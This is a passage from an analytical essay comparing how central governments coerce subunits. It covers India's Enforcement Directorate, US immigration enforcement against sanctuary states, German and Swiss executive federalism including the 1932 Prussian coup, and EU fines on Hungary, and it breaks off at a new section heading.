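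The Directorate's officers also cannot count on reaching a suspect. In January 2024, a crowd in a West Bengal village attacked a Directorate team and its central police escort as they went to search the house of a local politician from Banerjee's party. Three officers were hurt and the team left. The state police arrested the politician 55 days later.

### Two chief ministers in custody

On 31 January 2024 the Directorate arrested Hemant Soren over an alleged land fraud, just after he resigned as chief minister of Jharkhand. On 21 March it arrested Arvind Kejriwal of Delhi over alleged kickbacks from liquor licences, the first arrest of an Indian chief minister in office. Delhi is not a full state and its police answer to the Union, so Kejriwal's arrest shows little about what a state can resist. Jharkhand has its own police, who opened a case against Directorate officers on Soren's complaint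 but did not try to stop his arrest.

Soren's party stayed in power under a stand-in chief minister. In June the state's high court gave Soren bail, finding reason to believe that he was not guilty. He was chief minister again within a week and won the state election that November. Kejriwal ran Delhi from jail and resigned only after the Supreme Court released him in September. His party lost Delhi the following February, though it had been in office for ten years and might have lost anyway.

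Both sides can cite the conviction figures in their favour. In August 2024 the Union told Parliament that the Directorate had registered 5,297 laundering cases in ten years, with 40 convictions and three acquittals. That is a conviction rate of 93 per cent of decided cases, compared with the Central Bureau's 71 per cent in 2023, but under 1 per cent of all cases registered. Most of the other cases were still undecided. The government said in March 2025 that 193 of the Directorate's cases over the past decade had concerned politicians, and that two had ended in conviction. An accused politician can therefore spend months in jail on a charge that no court may decide for years.

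The Union replies that the agencies follow evidence, that judges review every arrest, and that politicians make up only about 3 per cent of the Directorate's cases, as Prime Minister Narendra Modi said in 2024. The percentage is about right, but the complaint is about which politicians are investigated. *The Indian Express* found that 115 of the 121 prominent politicians the Directorate investigated between 2014 and 2022 belonged to the opposition, compared with 14 of 26 under the previous government. In 2024 the newspaper examined 25 opposition politicians who had joined the BJP while facing corruption inquiries and found that 23 had since had some reprieve.

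### From dismissing governments to suspending ministers

It has become easier for the Union to arrest a chief minister than to dismiss one. Article 356 of the constitution lets the Union take over a state where constitutional government has broken down. It did so about 100 times between 1950 and March 1994, often to remove a rival party from power. In *S. R. Bommai v. Union of India* (1994), a nine-judge bench of the Supreme Court held that courts could review these takeovers, that a chief minister's majority should normally be tested by a vote in the state assembly, and that the Union may not dissolve the assembly before Parliament approves the takeover.

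From 1995 to 2021 the Union used the power about 29 times. Politics explains part of the fall, since for much of that period governments in New Delhi needed the support of regional parties to stay in office. But judges also enforced the rule. In 2016 the Supreme Court restored a government in Arunachal Pradesh, and a court-ordered vote restored another in Uttarakhand.

Judges have only begun to think about the Directorate in the same terms. In May 2025 the Supreme Court halted the Directorate's inquiry into Tamil Nadu's state-owned liquor company, and the Chief Justice accused the agency of violating the federal structure.

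The Constitution (130th Amendment) Bill, which the government introduced in August 2025, could combine the two methods. It would remove a prime minister, chief minister or other minister on the 31st day in custody on a charge that carries five years or more in prison. Soren spent almost five months in jail before he got bail, and Kejriwal spent 50 days there before his first, temporary release. Under the bill, both could have lost office without being tried. The government argues that nobody should govern from a cell and that the rule would bind the prime minister too. On paper it would, but the Directorate and the Bureau both answer to the prime minister's government.

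Most opposition parties refused to sit on the parliamentary committee examining the bill, but its draft report still softened it. The draft proposed suspending ministers instead of removing them, with the suspension ending automatically if the minister won an acquittal or the prosecution stalled (The Pioneer, *Panel reworks Bill to remove Chief Ministers*, 2026). It also proposed fast-track trials and a fixed list of offences. The committee then put off adopting the draft, and two opposition members withdrew their written dissents (Nair, *JPC defers PM-CM removal bill's adoption for more talks*, 2026). On 31 July the lower house gave the committee until the first day of the last week of the Winter Session (Mishra, *JPC examining bill to remove PM, CMs gets extension*, 2026). The session's dates are 21 to 30 December (Asianet Newsable, *Venugopal Attacks Modi Govt Over Short Winter Session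 of Parliament*, 2026), so the report should be due on about 28 December.

A constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of the votes in each house, which the government's own coalition lacks. This is less of an obstacle than it looked, because in the first days of December 2026 both houses passed a different amendment, on redrawing parliamentary seats. Outlook India's *Amit Shah Pushes Delimitation Agenda As Key Bills Tabled In Parliament* reports an opposition minister's dismay that two parties from outside the coalition were backing it, and an opposition MP's allegation that the government was using pressure from the Directorate to get it through. The allegation is unproven, but if it is even partly true, the agencies' power over individual politicians already affects votes on the constitution.

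### Twenty-two thousand immigration officers

Unlike policing in India, immigration in the United States is a federal responsibility, and the states cannot deport anyone. But for years Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that finds and deports people, took many of the people it arrested from county jails.

In July 2025 Congress gave ICE about $75 billion to spend over four years, on top of a regular budget of about $10 billion a year. By January 2026 the government said it had hired 12,000 officers and agents, raising the total from 10,000 to 22,000. The new total is about one for every 15,000 residents, nearly three times the density of the Prohibition service at its largest. But the Los Angeles Times' *California's 'No Vigilantes Act' requiring ID from immigration agents blocked* (2026) reports that by October ICE was quietly shedding many of the recruits.

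ICE has also enlisted state and local police. Section 287(g) of the immigration law allows it to train local officers and authorise them to do immigration work. It had 135 agreements to do this at the start of 2025 and more than 1,300 a year later, and since October 2025 it has offered to pay the trained officers' salaries. *Inside the 'Shadow Surge' Driving ICE Arrests to New Heights* (Villagran, 2026) describes help from the highway patrols of Texas and Florida, sheriffs in Ohio and city police in Missouri. ICE made nearly 51,000 arrests in August 2026, more than in any earlier month. By summer, arrests had more than doubled from the year before in 15 states and Washington, DC.

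### Jails and streets

When a sheriff's deputy books someone into a county jail, the person's fingerprints go automatically to the federal government. If ICE finds a match, it can send the jail a detainer, which asks the jail to hold the person for up to 48 hours past the release time so that ICE officers can pick them up. In Between The Lines' *New Data Finds Cities Collaborating with ICE Offer No Shield* (2026), Wanda Bertram of the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against mass incarceration, compares arresting people this way to shooting fish in a barrel. Courts have ruled that detainers are requests, and states with sanctuary policies limit or forbid compliance with them.

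Resisting states withhold jail space and deputies' time from ICE, but ICE still receives fingerprints from their jails. It therefore often knows who is being held there but has to arrest them somewhere else.

IPM's *Sanctuary policies are keeping prisoners in local jails away from ICE* (2026) reports an analysis by the news service Stateline of ICE arrests from January 2025 to 10 March 2026. Rates of arrest in jails were lowest in Oregon, Connecticut, Massachusetts, New York and Washington state, which have strict sanctuary policies, and among the highest in Wyoming, West Virginia, Mississippi and Alabama, which mostly limit or ban such policies. Those last four states and New Mexico had the highest overall arrest rates in the country, each with more than 300 arrests per 10,000 noncitizens.

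Tom Homan, President Trump's border adviser, had promised to flood sanctuary cities with street enforcement and to go easier on places that opened their jails. The evidence on street arrests is mixed. Seven of the ten states with the highest rates were cooperative, and the highest rate was in West Virginia, where a single operation arrested hundreds in a noncitizen population of only 17,100. Maine, Minnesota and Washington, DC, were also in the top ten. Florida, whose sheriffs cooperate enthusiastically, ranked 40th, which seems consistent with Homan's promise, but Washington state had about the same rate without cooperating. Prison Policy Initiative's *Cooperation with ICE doesn't stop community arrests* (2026), using later data, finds many street arrests in both kinds of state and fewer arrests overall in the states that refuse detainers.

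Refusing states may have lower numbers for other reasons, such as longer-settled immigrants or easier access to lawyers, so the gap probably overstates the policies' effect. New Mexico had one of the five highest rates of jail arrests. KRWG's *New Mexico's 'Immigrant Safety Act' doesn't stop all ICE arrests* (2026) presents this as a limit of the state's new law, but most of the arrests came before the legislature passed it in 2026. The story's stronger evidence is an advocate's observation that a jail employee who supports the deportations can call ICE without a formal agreement. In July the state's ethics commission sued the corrections department for cooperating too much.

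It is easier to estimate how much help refusal withholds. AMAC's *Sanctuary Cities Released 39,000 Illegal Aliens, Ignoring ICE Detainers* reports that the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours tougher enforcement, counted about 39,000 declined detainers between January 2025 and June 2026. New York City accounted for 12,750 and California's jails for almost 10,000. At its August 2026 pace, ICE arrests 39,000 people in a little over three weeks. The count doesn't exactly measure lost arrests, since ICE caught some of these people later and may not send requests to jails that always refuse. The Center emphasises who these people were, and its list includes 24 with homicide convictions and 75 awaiting trial for homicide. Those are a small part of the 39,000, but they are the cases that reduce support for sanctuary policies, and New Jersey's law of March 2026 makes exceptions for people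 charged with serious crimes.

### Who may give orders to whom

By July 2026 the Justice Department had brought 21 suits against sanctuary policies, according to ABC Color's *Juez desestima demandas de Trump contra las leyes santuario de inmigración* (2026). On 20 July Chief Judge Eric Tostrud, a Trump nominee, dismissed the one against Minnesota, Minneapolis, St Paul and Hennepin County. The department had claimed that the state's laws unfairly targeted federal agents and hindered their work, according to Police1's *Federal judge dismisses DOJ lawsuit targeting Minn. immigration laws* (2026). Tostrud ruled that the laws govern the work of state and local officials and don't stop federal officers from doing their jobs. The department had already lost to Illinois and, in June, to several New Jersey cities.

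New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, extended the principle in February by barring federal agents from using state car parks and buildings to stage raids. In September a federal judge dismissed the suit against her order, according to *States vs. Federal Overreach* by the States United Democracy Center, which helps states fight such cases.

California tried to regulate the federal agents themselves. One law banned officers from wearing masks, and another, the No Vigilantes Act, required them to show identification. In early 2026 Judge Christina Snyder blocked the mask ban because it exempted state police, but let the identification rule stand. She accepted the state's argument that the rule was like a speed limit, which federal drivers must also obey. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. On 14 October it ruled that the Act "attempts to directly regulate the United States", and that it did not matter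 how little the rule interfered with federal work. Judge Mark Bennett, who wrote the opinion, dissented in California's National Guard case nine days later.

The *Los Angeles Times* described that ruling as permanent, but Snyder issued the permanent injunction in November, in a two-page order covering both laws. According to Phillips (2026), the Justice Department said that identifying agents exposed them and their families to harassment and violence, while California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had argued that residents couldn't tell officers from criminals. Bonta's argument has some merit, and the ruling didn't reject it. It held only that a state may not write the rule, which leaves the matter to Congress.

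More than a dozen other states had been pursuing similar laws. Another California law restricted some of the weapons that federal agents use on crowds. Blaze Media's *Ninth Circuit SLAPS DOWN Newsom law restricting ICE operations* (2026) reports that Bill Essayli, a federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, said in September that he had advised the Department of Homeland Security to disregard that law, without waiting for a court ruling. He also told Governor Newsom that anyone who wants to regulate federal agents has to win a federal election.

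### What it costs to work alone

In the winter of 2025–26, the federal government tested in Minnesota how far numbers could make up for local help. Operation Metro Surge brought about 3,000 federal agents to the Minneapolis area, about five times the number of city police officers. Officials claimed about 4,000 arrests, or a little over one per agent for the whole operation. ICE's arrest total for August 2026 comes to more than two per officer in a single month. The comparison is crude because the August total includes people whom local police caught, but catching them is also part of what local police contribute.

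The operation cost local businesses hundreds of millions of dollars. In January agents shot dead two American citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti. Afterwards Homan offered to move agents elsewhere if local governments would open their jails or deputise their police, so he valued jail access even with 3,000 agents there. Trump replaced his homeland security secretary, and her successor promised quieter enforcement with more local help. By the summer, arrests in Minnesota had returned to their pre-surge level, according to News From The States' *ICE arrests in Minnesota return to pre-surge levels while soaring nationwide* (2026), while Texas, Florida, California and Georgia accounted for more than half of July's national total. California had refused to help, so a large enough federal presence can still make many arrests in a resisting state.

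Minnesota has about 1.7 per cent of the country's population. Policing every state as densely as the surge did there would take around 175,000 agents, eight times as many as ICE had at its announced peak. The federal government doesn't need that many while Texas and Florida lend it their police. If most states refused, it would have to concentrate on a few places at a time, much as it did in the 1850s, when it sent troops to Boston to return one man to slavery.

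India's agencies work on a different scale. State police registered most of the country's 5.8 million serious crimes in 2022, while the Directorate registered 5,297 cases in ten years. An agency with 2,000 posts could never replace the state police, but it can jail a chief minister with a few officers, an armed escort and a law that makes bail difficult. A large state police force therefore protects residents from mass enforcement more than it protects the state's leaders from arrest. Soren regained his office through a court's grant of bail and an election, with no help from the Jharkhand police.

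State and local officials in the United States have faced something similar on a smaller scale. *Agonistic Federalism*, a *Texas Law Review* article, describes federal agents arresting New York City's comptroller as he escorted an immigrant at a courthouse, and the indictment of New York's attorney general, who had brought a civil case against Trump. It also reports that federal agencies blocked state and local investigations into the deaths of Good and Pretti. Killing is a state crime, but the agencies controlled evidence that state detectives needed, and Minnesota's police could not make them share it.

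## Are German and Swiss subunits protected by administering federal law?

The American and Indian central governments can work inside hostile states because they have their own agents. The German and Swiss federal governments have far fewer, and their constitutions leave most of the administration of federal law to the Länder and the cantons. In his *Printz* dissent, Justice Breyer mentioned this arrangement's reputation for protecting subunits. But Germany's central government took over Prussia, by far the largest Land, in a single day in 1932.

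### From parliament to a family's front door

Immigration law shows how executive federalism differs from the American system. The Bundestag, Germany's elected parliament, passed an immigration act in March 2002. The act also needed a majority in the Bundesrat, the chamber where each Land government has three to six votes, depending on population. One of Brandenburg's ministers voted yes and another no, and the chair counted Brandenburg's votes as a yes. That December the Federal Constitutional Court annulled the act because a Land has to cast its votes as a block. The federal government then had to bargain with the Länder that had opposed the act, and a revised version, which includes today's Residence Act, took effect in January 2005.

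When a family seeks asylum in Thuringia, a federal office decides the claim. If it refuses and the courts agree, a local or Land office arranges the deportation. Land police drive the family from their flat to the airport, where the Federal Police take over. The federal interior minister cannot dismiss the officials who arrange the deportation or the Land police who carry it out. The Land's interior minister can also suspend deportations to particular countries for a few months on humanitarian grounds, as Thuringia did in the winter of 2014–15, but needs federal agreement to continue for longer.

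### What the federal government may order

Under article 83 of Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, the Länder execute federal laws "in their own right" unless the Basic Law provides otherwise. They set up the offices and mostly decide the procedure. Five other articles determine how far the federal government can intervene.

| Article | What the federal government may do | Who can stop it |
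|---|---|---|
| 84 | Check that a Land is applying federal law lawfully, and send commissioners to its ministries | The Bundesrat decides whether the Land broke the law, and the loser can go to the Constitutional Court |
| 85 | Instruct Land ministries how to carry out certain laws, such as those on nuclear power | The Constitutional Court, in narrow circumstances |
| 35 | Lend federal police to a Land that asks; in a disaster affecting several Länder, send police or troops and tell Länder to lend police to one another | The Bundesrat can end the measures for a wider disaster at any time |
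| 91 | Take command of a Land's police if the Land will not or cannot avert a danger to the democratic order | The Bundesrat can end it at any time |
| 37 | Compel a Land to meet its federal duties, and give instructions to all Länder for that purpose | The Bundesrat must agree beforehand |

No federal government has ever used article 37. Under article 84, the federal government can object only that a Land is breaking the law, not that it is applying the law badly or slowly. It can give instructions in individual cases only if a statute passed with the Bundesrat's consent allows them. The Residence Act allows instructions in a few situations, such as a threat to national security.

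Article 85 comes closer to making a Land a field office of the federal government. In the 1980s North Rhine-Westphalia's Social Democratic government would not license a nearly finished nuclear reactor at Kalkar. The federal environment minister instructed it on how to handle the licence, and the Land sued. In 1990 the Constitutional Court held that a Land must generally obey such an instruction even if it thinks the instruction unlawful. The Land lost, but the reactor never ran because the federal government gave up on it in 1991 after years of delay and rising costs. The Land's officials still had to do the licensing, and the federal government could not easily make them work faster by instruction.

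### Who employs the officials

The German federal government employs about half a million people, roughly a third of them soldiers. The Länder employ about 2.6 million and the municipalities about 1.8 million. The Land police forces employ somewhat under 300,000 people and the Federal Police, who mostly guard borders, railways and airports, about 55,000. This ratio is about five to one, compared with about seven to one for ordinary police work in the United States. The ratio is much higher in Switzerland, where the cantons and cities have around 19,000 police officers and the Federal Office of Police has about 1,000 staff, although the armed customs and border service adds a few thousand more.

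German Land tax offices also collect income tax and value added tax, including the federal government's share. A Land that stopped co-operating with the federal government could therefore interrupt federal income tax revenue, whereas an American state that did the same would not.

Land governments gained a say in making federal law largely because their officials carried it out. Until 2006, article 84 required the Bundesrat's consent to any federal law that regulated how Land offices worked. Because most laws need some procedure, more than half of all federal laws required consent. A reform that year allowed the Länder to depart from many federal rules on procedure in exchange for fewer vetoes, and the share requiring consent fell to about two in five.

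Land parliaments gained much less. A premier who votes in the Bundesrat helps write a law that binds all sixteen Länder, while the Land's own parliament loses the chance to write a different one. The Länder also set hardly any tax rates of their own. Bavarian voters can therefore influence federal policy through their Land government, but they have less freedom to run Bavaria their own way than one might expect from the size of its civil service.

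### The twentieth of July 1932

Prussia had a large police force as well as officials. In the Weimar Republic (1919–1933), it contained about three-fifths of Germany's population, and its authorities carried out much of the law of the Reich, the central state. Its interior minister, the Social Democrat Carl Severing, commanded 90,000 police, while the Treaty of Versailles limited the national army to 100,000 men. A review of Peter Lessmann's history of the force, *Die preußische Schutzpolizei in der Weimarer Republik* (1991), describes the police as first-class and well trained.

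The government that commanded this force was politically weak. In the Prussian election of April 1932, the Nazis and the Communists together won 219 of 423 seats. They would not work with each other, and no majority was possible without one of them, so Otto Braun's coalition stayed on as a caretaker. In June the Reich chancellor, Franz von Papen, a conservative who wanted an authoritarian state, lifted the ban on the SA, the Nazis' paramilitary force. Street violence grew, and on 17 July eighteen people died in clashes at Altona, near Hamburg. Papen used the deaths to argue that Prussia could not keep order, but President Paul von Hindenburg had signed an undated decree against the Prussian government on 14 July, three days before the clashes.

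On the morning of 20 July, Papen told Severing and two colleagues that he was taking over as Reich commissioner for Prussia. Severing answered that he would yield only to force. The army declared a state of emergency in Berlin and Brandenburg, which put the protective police there under its orders. That afternoon Papen's new police chief and two officers led Severing out of his ministry. Soldiers took Berlin's police leaders into custody and released them the next day, after they promised in writing to perform no more official acts.

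Historians give several reasons why nobody resisted. The Social Democrats' national leaders had decided on 16 July not to use the means of resistance they had, because they feared a civil war. The army had heavier weapons, and the SA and other right-wing paramilitaries would probably have joined it. Many police commanders were former army officers, and it was uncertain whether their men would fire on soldiers. The unions had defeated a coup in 1920 with a general strike, but more than five million Germans were now unemployed and could have replaced strikers. A national election was eleven days away, and the courts were still open. The government had also lost its majority, so it could not easily claim, in Madison's phrase, to have the people on its side.

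Historians still dispute whether these reasons were good enough. Karl Dietrich Bracher, who wrote a classic study of the republic's collapse, criticised the Social Democrats' passivity, whereas Heinrich August Winkler thinks a fight would have ended in a bloody defeat. Otto Klepper, Prussia's finance minister, who was in the room, wrote a year later that Papen had seemed very uncertain, and that the order to the army went out only once it was clear that Severing would do nothing. If Klepper was right, even the appearance of resistance might have made Papen hesitate. But Klepper was writing in exile, after Hitler had taken power, and had good reason to regret the missed chance.

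Prussia went to court, with Bavaria and Baden on its side. On 25 July the State Court refused to suspend the takeover while it considered the case. On 25 October it ruled that Prussia had not failed in its duties to the Reich, so the president had no right to punish it on that ground. But it also held that he could temporarily transfer Prussian ministers' powers to a commissioner to restore order. Bracher called the judgment one of "grotesque ambivalence". Braun's government kept the right to represent Prussia in the Reichsrat, the chamber of the Länder, and went on holding weekly cabinet meetings. Papen's commissioners kept the ministries and the police, and had already replaced many senior officials, above all Social Democrats.

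This case doesn't refute the strong claim about capacity, which is only that subunits need capacity, not that capacity is enough. It counts more against the weak claim. Prussia was stronger relative to the federal army than any American state has been since the Civil War, yet its strength did not delay the takeover by even a day. One reason is that professional officials obey whoever lawfully heads their ministry, or appears to. Once Papen had replaced the minister and the police chiefs, the rest of the Prussian administration obeyed the replacements. Another is that the Reich depended less on Prussia than today's federal government depends on the Länder. Since 1919 it had collected its main taxes through its own offices, so it could pay its soldiers without Prussian tax officials.

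Events nine years earlier suggest that the army's attitude mattered more than the subunit's strength. In autumn 1923 the Reich sent troops into Saxony and removed its left-wing government, which included Communists. Bavaria's right-wing government was defying Berlin more openly at the time, but the army's commander, Hans von Seeckt, was unwilling to send soldiers against it.

### Five days in March

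After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, Hermann Göring took charge of the Prussian police, and in February he enrolled about 50,000 members of the SA and other nationalist groups as auxiliaries. The police, who might have protected the republic, helped to arrest its supporters.

The remaining Länder held out until the national election of 5 March. An emergency decree of 28 February had allowed the Reich to take over powers in any Land that failed to restore order. Between 5 and 9 March the Nazis used the same method from Hamburg to Munich. SA men marched on public buildings and raised swastika flags. The Reich interior minister then cited the disorder as proof that the Land could not keep the peace and appointed a commissioner to run its police. Bavaria's premier, Heinrich Held, refused to give way, but Berlin had ordered the army to stay out, and he had lost control by the evening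 of 9 March.

Town halls were seized in much the same way. Bienert and Lüdicke, in *Die Durchsetzung der NS-Herrschaft in den Zentren und der Peripherie Preußens, 1932–1934*, describe how columns of the SA and the Stahlhelm, a veterans' league, marched in to occupy Magdeburg's city administration on 8 March. Thousands of people came to watch, and the police, by then under Göring, controlled the crowd and directed traffic.

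In January 1934 a law abolished the Land parliaments and made the Land governments subordinate to the Reich. Land offices continued to administer Reich law, but now as field offices of the Reich. In 1936 Heinrich Himmler took command of all German police.

### What the drafters changed

The Allies formally abolished Prussia in February 1947, and no Land today has much more than a fifth of Germany's population. The Allies rebuilt the Länder before they allowed a central government. In April 1949 their military governors told the drafters of the Basic Law that the federal government could have an office to collect information on subversive activities, but that it must have no police powers. The new republic had no federal border force until 1951 and no army until 1955. The Allies also objected to a single federal tax administration, which is why Land offices collect so much federal revenue.

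After Papen's 1932 takeover of Prussia, the drafters of the Basic Law relied mainly on votes and courts to protect the Länder, rather than giving them more force. Papen had needed Hindenburg's signature and his own. Under article 37 he would have needed the consent of a majority of the Land governments, perhaps including the two that joined Prussia's lawsuit. Article 79 also forbids any constitutional amendment that would abolish the division into Länder or their part in making federal law.

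Article 91 still allows the federal government to take command of a Land's police, which is part of what Papen did, but the Bundesrat can now end the measure at any time. This safeguard works only if most Land governments are independent of the federal government. In March 1933 the Nazis took control of nearly all of them within a week, so a vote of the Länder would have approved whatever Hitler wanted.

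### Cantons that prefer to do it themselves

The Swiss constitution covers this much more briefly. Article 46 of the *Federal Constitution of 18 April 1999 of the Swiss Confederation* (1999) obliges the cantons to implement federal law, and requires the Confederation to allow them "all possible discretion" and to take account of their particularities. Under Article 49, federal law takes precedence and the Confederation must ensure that the cantons comply with it.

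Health insurance shows how much discretion Swiss cantons can have in administering federal law. Everyone in Switzerland must buy it, and a federal law requires the cantons to reduce premiums for children in families with low and middle incomes. The federal parliament let each canton decide what counts as a middle income. Lucerne, which was short of money, set the limit for its 2017 reductions at 54,000 francs. In January 2019 the Federal Supreme Court ruled that this was too low to be what parliament had meant. Before the lawsuit, families with the same income had received help in one canton and none in another.

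Cantons also apply immigration law unevenly. In 2017 and 2018 Geneva gave residence permits to about 2,400 people who had been living there illegally, using a hardship clause in federal law that most German-speaking cantons apply sparingly. The federal migration office approved the permits, so Geneva got a policy close to an amnesty without defying the federal government or changing national law.

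Swiss voters have also refused the Confederation a police force for public order. In the 1970s, after terrorist attacks and protests against nuclear power stations, the government proposed a security police of about 1,200 officers, whom the cantons would supply and the Confederation would command in emergencies. Opponents forced a referendum, and on 3 December 1978 about 56 per cent voted no. Federalists objected to a central force, and many on the left expected the government to use it against strikers and demonstrators. The left also had some reason to worry about soldiers. In November 1932 the canton of Geneva asked for troops because it doubted its police could manage a demonstration, and army recruits shot thirteen people dead.

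Voters chose to keep a safeguard, so the vote is better evidence for the role of direct democracy than for the role of cantonal police. It did not test whether the cantons could resist the centre, because the Confederation sought voters' approval and accepted their refusal. The cantons later agreed to lend one another officers when one was overwhelmed, which weakened the case for a federal force.

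Swiss cantons, unlike the Länder, also set their own income tax rates, so a canton that dislikes a federal programme can pay for its own alternative. Any eight cantons can force a national vote on a federal law. Eleven did so in 2003 against a package of federal tax cuts that would have reduced their revenue. Voters rejected the package the following May, so the cantons won without withholding any officials.

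### Saxony-Anhalt prepares for a new interior minister

Germany may soon see how its rules work when the other Länder distrust a Land government. In Saxony-Anhalt's election on 6 September 2026, the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) won more than 43 per cent of the vote. Trapp (2026), in *„Eine bundesweite Gefahr“*, calls the Land's interior ministry, which runs its police and domestic intelligence office, an especially coveted prize. A majority requires 42 seats. According to dpa-AFX's *Verfassungsschutz wappnet sich für AfD-Regierungsbeteiligung in Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026), the AfD has 39, the Christian Democrats, the Left, the Greens and the Social Democrats together also have 39, and a small party, the BSW, has five.

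As of 4 December, no AfD government had tested federal supervision of Land police or intelligence, and reports up to that date describe only preparations. Parliament was due to vote on the AfD's candidate for premier, Ulrich Siegmund, on 8 December. He would lead the first AfD government of any Land (Stuttgarter Zeitung, *Was eine AfD-Regierung in Sachsen-Anhalt bedeuten würde*, 2026).

The preparations mostly concern information. Germany's federal and Land intelligence offices share a database, and Saxony-Anhalt's office has classified the Land's AfD branch as right-wing extremist, so Siegmund's interior minister would be in charge of the office monitoring his own party. *Schliessen die Länder die AfD von Geheiminformationen aus?* (Diemer 2026) reports that Thuringia's office called in September for cutting the connection to Saxony-Anhalt. In November the Bundestag changed the law so that,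 from 31 December, the federal office can restrict a Land's access when overriding security interests are at risk. Der Spiegel's *Wie schützt sich der Verfassungsschutz?* cites security officials who say that technical barriers are ready and can be activated at the press of a button.

The federal interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, played this down, telling reporters that intelligence offices had always shared information only with those who needed it. taz's *Letzte Innenministerkonferenz ohne AfD* also reports that the conference of federal and Land interior ministers changed its rules right after the election. It had decided everything unanimously for decades, but 13 of the 16 Länder can now pass a resolution, so that one AfD minister can't block the rest. The other Länder do not plan to exclude Saxony-Anhalt automatically. One Land minister said they would become cautious if Saxony-Anhalt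 replaced the officials they knew, or if those officials suddenly argued very differently.

American states that refuse to help ICE withhold their own jails and staff. Here the federal office would withhold data from the Land, which it could do easily and without a single officer in Magdeburg, the Land's capital. But Sinan Selen, the head of the federal office, told a Bundestag hearing in October that while full sharing might not be possible in sensitive areas, warnings of danger still had to reach the place where the harm would occur. If the federal office learned of a planned attack in Magdeburg, it would have to tell the police, who would answer to the minister it distrusted.

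Federal supervision would do little about the police, because article 84 covers the execution of federal laws and most rules on everyday policing are Land law. If an AfD minister purged the police leadership or told officers to ignore far-right marches, the federal government might have to use article 91 or article 37. Those articles, which would have hindered Papen, would then hinder a federal government trying to protect democracy. To use article 37, it would need at least 35 of the Bundesrat's 69 votes, four of which are Saxony-Anhalt's.

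## How does the European Union enforce its law without police?

The German federal government has a Federal Police and an army, even if few of their members work in Saxony-Anhalt, but the European Union has neither. The European Commission, which proposes Union laws and oversees how governments apply them, employs about 32,000 people for a population of 450 million. Almost everyone who applies those laws to individuals is therefore a national official, as in German executive federalism.

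### From a late flight to a court in Luxembourg

The Sturgeon family flew between Frankfurt and Toronto on Condor and got home about 25 hours late. A Union regulation of 2004 entitled passengers to as much as €600 if an airline cancelled their flight, but not if the flight was delayed. The family sued in Germany, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Union's Court of Justice in Luxembourg how to interpret the regulation. In 2009 the Luxembourg court ruled that passengers who arrive three or more hours late have the same right to compensation. German judges had to apply that ruling, and if an airline still refuses to pay, a German bailiff collects the money.

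This route depends on two rulings from the 1960s, which held that people can rely on Union law in their national courts and that Union law overrides conflicting national law. The route needs no Union official, but it does need somebody willing to sue and a judge willing to refer the question to the Court of Justice and obey its answer.

A regulation applies automatically in every member state, though governments may have to name an authority to run it. A directive sets requirements that each government must write into national law, usually within two years. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Enforcing EU law* (2024), governments missed 5,902 of 20,076 such deadlines between 2012 and 2023.

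If a government breaks Union law, the Commission can start an infringement action by sending a letter of formal notice. The European Commission's *December infringements package* (2025), for example, gave Belgium two months to answer the complaint that its regions and federal government had incorrectly written drinking-water rules into law. If the Commission isn't satisfied with the reply, it sends a formal opinion and can then go to the Court of Justice. A first judgment usually only declares the breach. To get a fine, the Commission normally has to wait, conclude that the government has ignored the judgment, and sue again. Its own targets allow up to six and a half years for its part of this process, and it has almost complete discretion over whether to begin.

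### How a fine works, and when it doesn't

The Commission proposes a daily fine by multiplying a flat rate by the severity of the breach (rated from 1 to 20), its duration (1 to 3) and a factor for the country's ability to pay. In 2017, when Belgium was late implementing a directive on high-speed internet networks, this came to €680 × 9 × 1.8 × 4.96, or about €54,600 a day. Belgium then passed more of the required law, so the Commission cut the severity rating to 1 and its request to about €6,000 a day. The Court set the fine at €5,000 a day in July 2019, and Belgium complied 106 days later.

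Most governments give way before they face a fine. About 97 per cent of infringement cases end before the Commission proposes one. The Court imposed fines in 47 cases between their creation in 1992 and the end of 2023. In 31 of those the government complied, on average 1.3 years later. The other 16 were still open, with €1.4 billion in penalties, and in 13 of them the government had been paying for more than three years. Italy had paid €262 million over illegal rubbish dumps and had still not dealt with them all after nine years. Cleaning up dumps is slow, so the delay may be due to weak administration rather than defiance.

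Hungary defied the Court over asylum. In December 2020 the Court ruled that Hungary was unlawfully denying people the chance to claim asylum and pushing them back across the Serbian border. Viktor Orbán's government kept the policy and required most people to declare their intention to seek asylum at a Hungarian embassy abroad before they could apply. In June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million plus €1 million a day. The daily fine was about sixty times what the Commission had asked for. TRT World's *EU's top court fines Hungary $216M for not following asylum laws* quotes the judges as calling Hungary's conduct "an unprecedented and exceptionally serious breach of EU law".

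Hungary didn't pay, so the Commission deducted the money from other Union funds owed to the country. Népszava's *Több mint 300 milliárd forintba került eddig az Orbán-kormány riogatása a menekültekkel* put the total at €930 million in June 2026. At €1 million a day, it had reached about €1.1 billion by early December.

Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar, but the policy continued. Magyar extended the migration emergency, which allows the immediate returns, to the end of the year. *Migration* (2026), in Magyar Nemzet, a newspaper close to Orbán's party, pointed out that the fine binds the state whichever party governs, and that the Commission cannot change what the Court imposed. Magyar's government left the fine out of its 2027 budget, although HírTV's *Migrációs paktum* (2026) noted in October that nobody had confirmed an agreement to end it. Kommersant's *Венгрия приближается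 к отмене миграционного штрафа ЕС* reports that a settlement may depend on both the emergency and the embassy rule expiring on 31 December. Márton Hajdu, an MP from Magyar's party, expects a deal soon, but according to Euronews' *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines* (2026), the Commission insists on full compliance with the Court's rulings.

Withheld funds are a much larger threat than the fine. Mediafax's *Victorie pentru Peter Magyar* reports that the Union had frozen €16.4 billion over corruption and the rule of law when Magyar took office. The fine, at €1 million a day, would take 45 years to reach that amount. The Commission approved the release of €4.2 billion in September 2026, and later most of another €10 billion, after Magyar's government passed reforms of the courts and public purchasing. The last €2.2 billion remains blocked over academic freedom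 and LGBT rights.

Freezing the money seems to have led to reforms, though mainly from a government that had promised them anyway. Orbán held out for years while the EU froze billions. He did change some laws on the courts, and in December 2023 the Commission released about €10 billion, one day before a summit at which he was threatening to block membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission denied any connection. Voters may have turned against Orbán partly because of the frozen money, which Magyar promised to recover, but Magyar also campaigned on corruption and inflation.

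### Why the Commission sues less often

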